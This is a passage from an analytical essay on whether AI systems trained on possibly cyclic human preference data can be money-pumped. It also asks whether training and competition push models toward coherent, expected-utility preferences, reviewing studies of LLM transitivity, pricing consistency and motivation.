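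### How cyclic is real preference data?

Liu and colleagues assume that each of at least three annotators ranks n responses independently, either at random or with some responses more likely to be ranked first. In both cases, they argue, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The chance that one response beats all the others also falls towards zero. With three annotators, it roughly halves each time n quadruples.

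These results depend on the size of the panel. In the model of unequal responses, the chance that an annotator ranks y above y′ follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so if the whole population voted, the majority would almost always favour the response with the higher score, and there would be no cycles unless scores were nearly tied. The cycles arise because a few annotators are a noisy sample. The cycles could still mislead a developer who relies on small panels, but they aren't evidence that people collectively have cyclic preferences. A cycle somewhere among millions of possible responses also doesn't imply one among the few that a good model is likely to give.

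With only three responses, cycles are uncommon even under assumptions that favor them. If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues find about 6% when they choose at random what share of the population holds each ranking. Real annotators agree more than random ones would, because some responses are plainly better than others.

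Zhang and colleagues give examples from UltraFeedback that they say contain cycles even when the criterion stays the same. Because the examples are hand-picked, they show that cycles can occur but not how often.

The benchmark results are only indirect evidence about cycles in the training data. If the data contained many cycles that mattered for the tests, a model that can represent them should have a clear advantage. With 8 billion parameters, the General Preference Model and Bradley–Terry scored about the same on RewardBench 2. But most questions in these benchmarks have a response that the designers consider correct, so the benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting cycles. Where the General Preference Model did better, its extra numbers may have helped in some way other than representing cycles. The hybrid model's cyclic part is not a reliable measure of cycles either. It is purely cyclic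 only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that theirs did not, so it probably included some of the ranking.

A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle. To measure how common cycles are, researchers would have to ask many people to compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt. They would also have to repeat some of the questions, as Baillon and colleagues did with gambles, to find out how many cycles would arise just from people answering the same question inconsistently.

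## Whether a system trained this way can be exploited

Even if annotators' choices contained many cycles, a language model trained on them would not necessarily accept trades that form a cycle. The data record what people chose, the preference model predicts those choices, and the policy is the language model that developers deploy. An exploiter can take money only from the system that answers his offers, which is normally the policy, and a cycle in the data may disappear before it reaches the policy.

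### From the data to the policy

A cycle can disappear when developers fit the preference model. If they fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes of the 100 budget delegates, it ranks A first, C second and B last. This ranking removes the cycle by reversing two of the three majorities. The model predicts that 55% of delegates prefer A to C and 55% prefer C to B, but in fact 55% prefer C to A and 55% prefer B to C.

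Even if a preference model represents a cycle, the policy trained on it may not have one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 51% of people prefer the first response to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. But 53% prefer a fourth response to the first, 52% prefer it to the second, and 51% prefer it to the third. The Nash policy always gives the fourth response, so the cycle doesn't affect what users see.

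When no response beats all the others, the Nash policy randomizes among several. But sampling A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 does not involve comparing any two of them. A request to choose between A and B is a new prompt, and training the system to write budgets does not determine its answer.

A system's choices can also form a cycle even when it has no cyclic preference at any one time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices may come from several competing rankings. Each ranking is free of cycles, and a cycle appears only when researchers pool the samples. If the model keeps to one ranking throughout a conversation, there is no cycle to exploit within it.

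Answers to questions are an imperfect guide to actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to language models' answers and used them to predict how the models would play the last round of several games, where no planning is needed. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted.

### Two meanings of "unexploitable"

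In game theory, a strategy is exploitable if an opponent can beat it. The Nash policy is unexploitable in this sense because no rival policy wins more than half of comparisons against it. This property neither implies nor follows from the kind of unexploitability in the coherence argument, which means that no series of trades leaves the agent with a sure loss.

The difference comes from what the opponent knows. In the training game, both players choose their responses without seeing the other's. Someone who sells swaps can first look at what the agent has. Against the budget policy, a rival who saw each response before answering could reply to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. It would win

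1/6 × 55% + 1/6 × 70% + 2/3 × 55% = 57.5%

of comparisons. If the system also accepted any swap that most people would call an improvement, the exploiter could charge it for each one, as in the pump after the draw. The policy's record in the training game says nothing about whether it would accept.

A system that always answers A and refuses every trade cannot be money-pumped, but it is still exploitable in the game-theoretic sense, because a rival that always answers C beats it 55% of the time.

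### A reward that fits the Nash policy

The Nash policy can look like a reward maximizer even when the preferences behind it are cyclic. With a closeness penalty of weight τ, the policy π* at equilibrium is the best reply to itself. If the rival is fixed at π*, the rival's own penalty is a constant, so π* maximizes

Σ π(y) P(y over π*) − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

This is the objective of standard RLHF, with the reward

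r(y) = P(y over π*).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the total. It follows that

P(y over π*) − τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

is the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y over π*)/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in logarithms and describes it as the target of every algorithm of this kind.

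So a fixed reward explains the policy. But it takes very little for a policy to have such a reward. Take any policy π that gives some probability to every response the reference model might give, and to no others. Define

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

For any policy ρ, this reward minus the penalty simplifies to −τ × KL(ρ, π). That is zero when ρ equals π and negative otherwise, so π is the only optimum. The same argument works if π picks its answers by rolling dice.

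In both cases we derive the reward from the finished policy, so we can't use it to predict the policy. The reward also doesn't carry over to new situations, as the budget example shows. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the reference model gives all available responses equally often.

| Available responses | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | reward | 0.517 | 0.436 | 0.512 |
| | probability | 42% | 18.5% | 39.5% |
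| A and C | reward | 0.469 | – | 0.519 |
| | probability | 38% | – | 62% |

With all three responses available, A has a higher reward than C because A does well against B. Without B, the order reverses. If the system had one fixed reward for each response, removing B would leave the ratio of A to C unchanged. Changing the reference model can also reverse the order. If the reference model gives B only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and C, the policy gives A 38% of the time and C 61%.

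Munos and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ordinary reward models. A response's score is an implicit comparison with the other responses in the training data, so the score can change if those responses change.

The reward also isn't the utility function the coherence argument needs. An expected utility maximizer with the rewards in the first row would give A every time. The system varies its response only because of the penalty, which is not an average over responses. Being optimal for the reward and penalty together therefore doesn't make the system representable as a utility maximizer in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

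Without the penalty, the reward explains even less. The Nash policy is then a maximal lottery, which ties with every response in its mix. In the budget example, A, B and C all have a reward of 0.5, so any mix of the three maximizes it. The reward therefore doesn't explain why the Nash policy gives C four times as often as A.

### One answer per prompt

What follows about deployed systems is inference from the theory, with the budget cycle as the example, and not a report of experiments.

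A system that writes one response to each prompt and then stops cannot be money-pumped, because it holds nothing it could trade and receives no second offer. A user who asks again may get C after A, but the system has not paid for the change.

This protection fails if the answers themselves commit someone to a trade. For example, a bicycle shop might agree to buy or sell a used bicycle at whatever price its assistant quotes. If the assistant randomly quotes €100 on some occasions and €120 on others, a customer can buy at the lower price, ask again, and sell the bicycle back at the higher one. The varying quotes make this possible without any preference cycle. A Nash policy that mixes quotes has this problem, as does any other language model that samples its answers. The shop can solve it by keeping a record of past quotes and requiring the assistant to follow it.

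### Repeated requests to revise

Suppose the system has written a budget and the user keeps asking it whether to revise the budget. Each revision uses computing time. The system's response depends on how developers trained it to handle the question.

A system trained to treat each request as a fresh prompt draws from the same mixture each time. For the budget policy, the new draft differs from the old one half the time. After ten requests, the system has paid for ten drafts and has the same chances of A, B and C as at the start.

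A system trained to compare its current draft with one alternative at a time can return to a draft it has already replaced. This can happen if most people prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the system switches to C, then to B, then back to A. A majority would approve each of the three revisions, yet the system ends with the draft it started with. An exploiter who sells computing time would profit from this, but the computing time is wasted even without an exploiter.

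Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, ask which of two complete conversations is better rather than judging each turn separately, because the value of a turn depends on what comes later. For example, a chatbot that asks for more details may look worse than one that answers at once until the user replies. They train the policy towards the equilibrium of a game between policies that each produce whole conversations.

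At each step, their method compares where the conversation may still lead with what the rival policy would achieve from the beginning. A good choice must therefore compare well even with policies that would never have reached this point. By contrast, Gustafsson's principle of separability, on which the upfront pump relies, requires the agent to ignore everything it can no longer reach.

This suggests that training on whole conversations would produce something like resolute choice. In the upfront pump, the agent holds A and can pay to keep it, then swap it for B, then swap it for C. Suppose the judges see the payment and dislike it, so that A with a fee does worse than A against every alternative. A policy that sometimes paid the fee would then lose to one that had the same chance of ending with each proposal but never paid, so it could not be the Nash policy. The Nash policy refuses to pay,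 takes B one time in six and, if it still has A at the last offer, swaps it for C four times in five. It ends up with the maximal lottery.

The two meanings of "unexploitable" are closer when the training game includes the trades. A Nash policy for whole conversations may still pay for a swap it prefers, but not for a result it could have had for free. Lang and colleagues do not test this. In one of their experiments, a teacher guides a simulated student through a topic, and their method outperformed single-turn training and multi-turn RLHF. In another, a car dealer tries to get a high price, and their method matched training on an explicit reward. Neither experiment involved a series of offers built around a preference cycle.

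In practice, the policy learns to refuse only the kinds of offer it meets in training, and only if the judges notice the cost. The closeness penalty also preserves some of the reference model's tendencies. If paying the fee lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points and τ is 0.1, training reduces the odds of paying, relative to getting the same result for free, by only about 39%. If the reference model often paid needless fees, the trained system would still pay many of them.

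A system trained in other ways can use memory as a simpler defence. A language model can usually see earlier drafts in the conversation, so it could stop when a revision would restore one of them. Developers could also limit it to one revision. But the model won't necessarily check its earlier drafts, and a one-revision limit will sometimes leave a mistake in the text.

### Trading on a cyclic preference model

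The easiest system to exploit would use the preference model to decide on trades. Suppose a program holds A, one of the three budget proposals, and uses a General Preference Model, the kind that Zhang and colleagues trained to reproduce cycles, to predict whether people would prefer another. It will pay up to €100 for each unit of log-odds in the new proposal's favour. An exploiter can sell it C for €20, then B for €20, then A for €84, after which it has A again and is €124 poorer. This program is myopic by design, because the preference model takes only two options as input.

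The same program would be safe from this money pump if it used a Bradley–Terry model, because its prices around any loop would add up to zero. But the model gets two majorities wrong. As a compromise, a developer could use both parts of Huang and colleagues' hybrid model to judge responses but only its single score to decide on trades. The program would then ignore some real majorities when trading.

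Preference models that read both responses in one prompt have a further weakness, because their output can depend on the order of the responses. If such a model tends to favour whichever response comes second, an exploiter who controls the order can charge the program to swap A for B and then charge it again to swap B back for A. This works with only two options, even if people's preferences contain no cycle. The General Preference Model does not have this weakness.

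Adding memory helps, but how much depends on the rule the program follows. If it refuses to buy back anything it has already held, it would pay €40 to move from A to C to B, then stop. This avoids a money pump in the strict sense, but 70% of people would rather have kept A for free. Thornley's rule is never to take an option if you have already turned down one you prefer to it. Under that rule, the program would stop at C, having paid €20 for a proposal that most people prefer to A. Foresight alone would not be enough, because the program would still be vulnerable to the upfront pump.

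A program that drew once from the maximal lottery would need a commitment outside the preference model to keep the option it drew, because swapping any such option for another would still count as an improvement under that model.

### Sure losses in tests of language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on cyclic preferences, made it a series of priced offers and measured its losses. The closest evidence is from models trained in other ways. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences, as well as sets of bets that exploit their inconsistent probabilities. This supports the claim that current models can have exploitable preferences, but it doesn't show how a system trained by the Nash methods would respond, or how much a record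 of past trades would protect it.

Andrews also describes indices that measure how much money an adversary could in principle extract from a set of inconsistent purchases. Such an index would be useful for comparing models, but an agent that remembers its trades or keeps to a plan may lose less than the measured amount.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied language models that judge exchanges for someone else, a case closer to the trading program. They asked the models how much a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. That payment should equal the difference between the prices given for the two items. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers.

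This could cost money. Suppose a model values one painting at €30 and another at €20, but values exchanging the second for the first at €15. An assistant that owns the €20 painting and trades at these values would pay €15 for the exchange, sell the €30 painting at that price, and buy back the other for €20, losing €5. In many systems of this kind, developers first fit a utility function to the model's answers and the assistant acts only on that function, which avoids this loss. The assistant may still make trades that the person dislikes, because the fitted function need not match what she wants.

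Other researchers have tested whether models' probabilities expose them to sure losses. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events built from stock returns and computed the largest profit that someone betting against them could guarantee. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of whether a model gives the same event the same probability under two descriptions. If the probabilities differ, someone can buy a bet on the event from the model at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. These tests concern beliefs, so an agent could fail them without having cyclic preferences, or pass them and still be open to a money pump.

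Unlike these experiments, Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues from how language models work. It claims that because they predict the next word, their choices between actions are guaranteed to be intransitive, so an exploiter can money-pump them. Even if their choices are intransitive, concluding that they can be pumped requires an assumption about how the system handles a series of offers. A language model inside a program that logs every trade and blocks any that completes a loop may have intransitive preferences and lose nothing to the classic money pump.

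## Whether training and competition make preferences coherent

The coherence argument's second premise, avoidance, is that sufficiently capable AI systems will not be exploitable. Tests of today's language models cannot settle it, because it concerns systems that developers have worked on for longer and that have had to compete for users. Whether such systems lose their exploitable preferences depends on how damaging those preferences are and how difficult they are to remove.

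### The pressure towards coherence

Developers make AI systems more capable by improving their design and training, and by keeping the systems that perform well and abandoning the rest. Customers' spending strengthens that selection. AI systems also contribute by generating training data and finding better training methods. If exploitability makes a system less competent, these efforts should make systems less exploitable.

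Grace describes a force towards coherence that can act in three ways. A system may notice that it is wasting resources and reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to think about axioms. Suppose you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI assistant buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Even if the assistant is consistent because it always values red balls more on Tuesdays, you still have a reason to change it.

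Grace argues that a system can need correcting even though some utility function fits any behaviour. She thinks the pressure to become coherent depends on the preferences the system really has, not on those an observer could read into its behaviour. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership without the classes it upgraded for. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money.

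Grace expects such reforms to be modest. If a system has no preference about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, she thinks it more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop some strange new taste. (A system with a preferential gap like this one can also avoid losses without closing it, as Thornley and Petersen showed.)

She does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still have the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although engineers sometimes achieve the same results faster than evolution did. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. If a system has nothing like preferences inside it, the pressure can come only from its makers and competitors.

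### What an exploitable preference costs

An agent with cyclic preferences can be money-pumped only by an exploiter who knows about the cycle, wants to use it, and can supply the goods. If the cycle concerns a rare mineral, for example, only someone who has the mineral can exploit it. Cycles can also waste resources without an exploiter. Omohundro's agent wastes fuel by driving in circles between three cities, but that is an obvious fault for its makers to fix.

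Coherent preferences also give a system only limited protection from exploitation. Fraudsters rely on false information, skilled investors on knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful states on threats. All three methods work on an expected utility maximizer. An exploiter who finds no cycle in a system's preferences can use one of them instead, so a developer with limited time may protect the system better by teaching it to recognize lies or understand the stock market than by making its preferences coherent.

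Some successful organizations have cyclic preferences. A company board that votes by majority can end up with a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent, as the budget delegates did. Democracies can produce a similar pattern over time, when each new government reverses part of what the last one did. Companies face harsh competition, yet many boards vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other benefits.

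But boards keep minutes, a chair controls the agenda, and reopening a decision takes time. These procedures help keep a board from trading in a cycle like the myopic agent in the classic money pump, much as a resolute agent's plan does. The example shows that competition need not make an organization's preferences transitive, but not that an organization could survive if it paid for every swap a majority liked.

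More capable agents may find coherence harder. Some researchers have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate. An agent that notices more about the world can have preferences about more things, which leaves more room for inconsistency. An animal that cares only about the amount of food cannot have cyclic preferences based on taste, price and health. The comparison is only suggestive, since people also face choices that animals never do.

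### What coherence costs

Consistency over many options takes a lot of computation. Suppose a manager is choosing a team from 50 applicants, and each applicant's value depends on who else is on the team. There are 2⁵⁰ possible teams, about a quadrillion, and each additional applicant doubles the number. She cannot compare them all, and a faster computer would let her handle only a few more applicants.

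*Computationally Tractable Choice* adds to expected utility theory the axiom that an agent must not make choices that would require solving problems believed to be fundamentally hard. An agent that satisfies this axiom and the usual ones must choose as if it divided its decisions into smaller ones and made each separately, which economists call choice bracketing. This works well only if the value of the whole is close to the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a manager hiring a team would have to judge the applicants more or less one by one and ignore how they work together.

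The paper also proves that an agent with limited computing power can be better off using rules of thumb that look irrational. The manager might start with the best applicant and keep adding whoever fits best with the people already chosen. Her choices from different lists of applicants may then contradict one another, but her teams may be better than if she had ignored teamwork to stay consistent. An AI system in her position has the same reason to tolerate some inconsistency. It can still come close to maximizing expected utility, especially if it describes its options coarsely or limits itself to a few common kinds of decision.

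An AI system that helps design its successor faces a different problem. Suppose the budget agent builds a successor that shares its preferences except that it prefers A to C. This removes the cycle, but the successor will now pay to replace C with A, which the budget agent considers a change for the worse. Reversing either of the other two preferences instead would create the same problem with a different pair of options. The budget agent therefore has a reason to keep the cycle unless it expects exploiters to take more than the successor would misspend. It could avoid both losses by giving the successor the same preferences and a rule against paying to complete a loop.

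### Competition among exploiters

Laibson and Yariv (2007) argue in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect people with odd preferences from exploitation. A monopolist could exploit a consumer whose preferences change over time, but when many sellers compete for her business, they bid away the profit from doing so. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour.

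Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that, with these costs, a money-losing series of trades is plausible only if an agent mispredicts its own behaviour. A myopic agent is similarly vulnerable.

The theorem does not directly cover the budget agent, because it was not designed for cycles among goods and it assumes that preferences are separable over time. Separability means roughly that the value of what a consumer gets in one period does not depend on what she gets in another. Competition among exploiters would still lower the price of each swap until a myopic agent paid only for paperwork and transport. A company that made all the offers on a platform could charge the full price.

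This kind of competition weakens the case for avoidance. If rival sellers protect an incoherent system from large losses, the system gains less by becoming coherent, and competition eliminates it more slowly.

### A weaker premise

Training and competition should tend to remove inconsistencies that cause large losses, occur often and are easy to fix, especially those that people can find and exploit. This pressure should bring a capable system closer to maximizing expected utility in its everyday dealings with people. But its preferences may still be cyclic in choices it rarely faces, and in common ones it may avoid losses by checking a record of its trades, without changing its preferences.

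This weaker premise no longer supports the conclusion that capable systems will be representable as utility maximizers. But it still implies that models' choices should become more consistent as the models become more capable, at least where consistency is an advantage.

### Rankings of outcomes

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function, and that the fit improves as models get larger. The weaker premise predicts this. But larger models also interpret questions more reliably. A small model that often picks whichever option comes first will look incoherent whatever it prefers. A larger model may look more coherent only because its choices depend on the content of both options, even if training has not removed any exploitable preference.

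Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas. Three concerned saving lives, for example 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a certain nationality or religion, and the fourth concerned political policies. For each model and area, Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstonian model, which, like Bradley–Terry, gives every outcome a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. Its predictions for choices left out of the fitting were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

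The models' choices in these areas therefore mostly follow a ranking, and Zhou and Ackerman report that the models also passed their checks for transitivity. High accuracy alone would not rule out cycles. Suppose an agent ranks 20 outcomes consistently except for a cycle among the top three. That one cycle is enough for an exploiter, but the best ranking still predicts 189 of the agent's 190 pairwise choices, or 99.5%.

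A good fit on choices between sure outcomes doesn't show whether an agent satisfies independence, because that axiom concerns lotteries. An agent with the Allais preferences still ranks $5 million above $1 million and $1 million above nothing. The regret agents described earlier would also fit well, since they always prefer the sure outcome with the higher utility. To test independence, a researcher has to offer a choice between gambles and then mix the same third prospect into both options, at probabilities where an agent with Allais preferences would switch.

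Completeness is difficult to test because the language model has to choose. Suppose it has a preferential gap between saving 60 pandas and saving 20 tigers, and picks each half the time. The fitted model will give the two outcomes equal scores, as if the language model were indifferent. Researchers could detect the gap by raising the number of pandas to 90. If the language model still splits its choices evenly between 90 pandas and 20 tigers, yet nearly always prefers 90 pandas to 60, no single set of scores can explain its choices. This adapts Thornley's sweetening test to choices that are partly random.

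### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of choice. They asked twelve models to pick an investment portfolio, with each portfolio described only by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Seven were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to answer with a single letter, so none reasoned first. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly for the open models and mostly estimated it from repeated answers for the proprietary ones.

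The transitivity test used chains in which a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also preferred A to C. A model choosing at random would pass half the time. Eleven of the twelve models passed at least 95.7% of the time, and four of them passed every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed only 85.7% of the time, so about one in seven of its chains formed a cycle.

Four pairs of related models allow a rough comparison by size. The table also includes a second score, which measures how well the odds of choosing one portfolio over another hold steady when a third, worse than both, is added. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means a threefold change.

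| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity, smaller | Transitivity, larger | Stable odds, smaller | Stable odds, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.503 |

In all four pairs, the larger model is at least as transitive as the smaller one. This fits the idea that coherence rises with scale, though four pairs is a small sample and three of the smaller models had little room to improve. The larger model's odds are less stable in three of the pairs, but this may not count against the idea, because the stability score partly measures how decisive a model is. When a model's preferences are strong, a small change in how it evaluates the portfolios multiplies its odds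 by a large factor, often without changing its choice. Apart from Gemma 2, the open models' stability scores fall steadily as their preferences get stronger.

Buchanan and Foster call the second test "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and an agent can satisfy either without the other. Their completeness score is also narrower than the completeness axiom, because it measures how often a model answers with one of the offered letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it assigned about a quarter of its probability to other words. Neither score directly shows whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies.

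The transitivity results also depend on showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, because models often favour a letter or a position. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But a deployed model sees only one order, so when two portfolios are nearly equal, it may share the weakness of order-sensitive preference models.

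The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Offered a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, or a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, the first model would take the higher return and the second the lower risk. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' preferences. It is an expected utility formula, but the fit is no test of independence, because the models never saw the probabilities that the axiom is about.

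Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same formula with two values of β that they chose, one nearly risk-neutral and one clearly risk-averse. The model's choices closely matched both. Developers can therefore train a model to follow a chosen utility function for one kind of choice. This supports Grace's suggestion that makers can bring about coherence, but it also means that a model's coherence may reflect its training target rather than any general pressure.

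### Tests of the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on models from several families, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Across families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Reasoning models also tended to maximize expected money without being told to. For example, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average.

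In the tests for continuity and independence, the models were explicitly told to maximize their monetary gain. A model that passes has understood the goal and done the arithmetic, which is little evidence of what it would prefer without that instruction. The published example for independence is also easy. The choice is between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Someone with the Allais preferences would answer correctly, because the first gamble is at least as good whatever happens.

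In the continuity test, the models chose between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble once and did not switch back. An agent that refuses any risk of getting only $10 violates continuity, but it would still pass, because it would take the $20 until the chance of $30 reached 100% and then switch once. No finite list of probabilities could expose this agent, because an agent that satisfies continuity could make the same choices if it needed a chance of $30 slightly higher than the highest one tested below 100%.

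In the completeness test, models answered each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and passed if they gave the same answer both times. They could answer "Indifferent", so a model with a preferential gap could pass by giving that answer twice. When asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about interest rates, could not settle on one to assume, and answered "Indifferent". This seems more like a preferential gap than true indifference, in which one more dollar would decide the choice.

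In another example, the model had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that it cannot receive money and should therefore say it was indifferent, then chose the $30. The choice looks rational, but it does not follow from the model's written reasoning.

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' emotions, by asking them to act as someone afraid or angry or by altering their internal activity directly. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly but changed the preferences much more. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost stopped gambling, however good the odds. A model can therefore be fairly coherent within each prompt but have a different utility function from one prompt to the next. An exploiter who controls the prompts could buy from it under one prompt and sell to it under another.

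### Prices that don't add up

An agent may rank goods consistently and still put inconsistent prices on the differences between them. Suppose an assistant prefers A to B and B to C, and values each step at €10 but the direct move from C to A at €25. Its preferences among the three goods contain no cycle. An exploiter sells it A for C plus €24, then pays it €11 to trade A for B and another €11 to trade B for C. The assistant has C again and is €2 poorer. Its preferences do form a cycle once money is part of the outcome, but comparing the goods alone would not reveal it.

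Ford and colleagues looked for inconsistencies of this kind by asking models what someone else would pay. They described nine imaginary customers looking for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They tested six models: GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, so the researchers could separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They then looked for the set of values that came closest to explaining all the answers about each customer.

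For five of the models, no single set of values could explain the answers about any of the nine customers. For Qwen, the answers ruled out a single set of values for four of the nine. This doesn't show that Qwen was the most consistent, because its errors on hotels were the largest of any model, and more random variation in its answers may have made its inconsistencies harder to confirm. The typical error left after the best fit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different structure.

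Most of the inconsistency came from a mismatch between the prices a model gave for two items and its direct answer about exchanging one for the other. Depending on the model, the two clearly disagreed in 42% to 88% of cases and favoured different items in 2% to 13%. Results varied more across models when a direct comparison of two items was checked against a comparison through a third item. These answers clearly disagreed in 6% of cases for Qwen and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but they almost never favoured different items.

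These are judgements about other people, so they aren't evidence that the models themselves have incoherent preferences. The analysis also assumes that an item's value minus its price measures how good a deal is, which isn't true for a customer who would run out of money. And Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers might be no more consistent.

Tak and colleagues found another pricing inconsistency when they asked the models about their own trades. They asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an item it had just received, such as a plain coffee mug, and the highest price it would pay for the same item. People usually ask for more than they would pay, which prevents some trades but doesn't lose them money. In every model tested, the average selling price was lower than the average buying price. If a model traded at those prices, someone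 could repeatedly buy the mug from it and sell it back for more. For Qwen3-4B, the gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompt said that someone else wanted to buy the item.

So reasoning models that satisfied the axioms more often had a simple exploitable pattern in a test that the axiom scores did not cover. The pattern would be easy to fix, and the weaker premise predicts that developers would fix it once it cost someone money.

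### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

A model may consistently choose one outcome over another without doing anything to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models that had ranked a set of outcomes. They asked each model to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical incident, or a translation from Chinese into English. They told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was selected as the best. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

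Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work in both orders, without being told which prize had been on offer, and the majority decided. There were 8,400 pairs. The researchers used the same procedure to compare other kinds of prompt.

| Prompts compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked prize or help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
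| Direct urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In every combination of model and task, the models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. Urging them to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. This rules out the explanations that the models were already doing their best or that the judges could not tell good work from bad. A larger difference in utility between the two prizes didn't help either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. On the essay task, the prizes still had no effect when the models could reason first.

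When the prize was something harmful, the models produced worse work, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. So the models did not simply ignore what the prompt said about prizes, as they might have if they did not believe in the sponsor. But the researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the worse work may be a trained reaction to harmful content and not the effect of a preference.

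Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods do not find desires of the kind that motivate people and animals. The evidence is good for the outcomes and tasks they studied, because the interval includes only small effects. But they did not test the strongest available models, and a preference could affect a model's behavior in ways other than how well it writes. They cite a 2026 study in which Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which causes the models advised people to donate to and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

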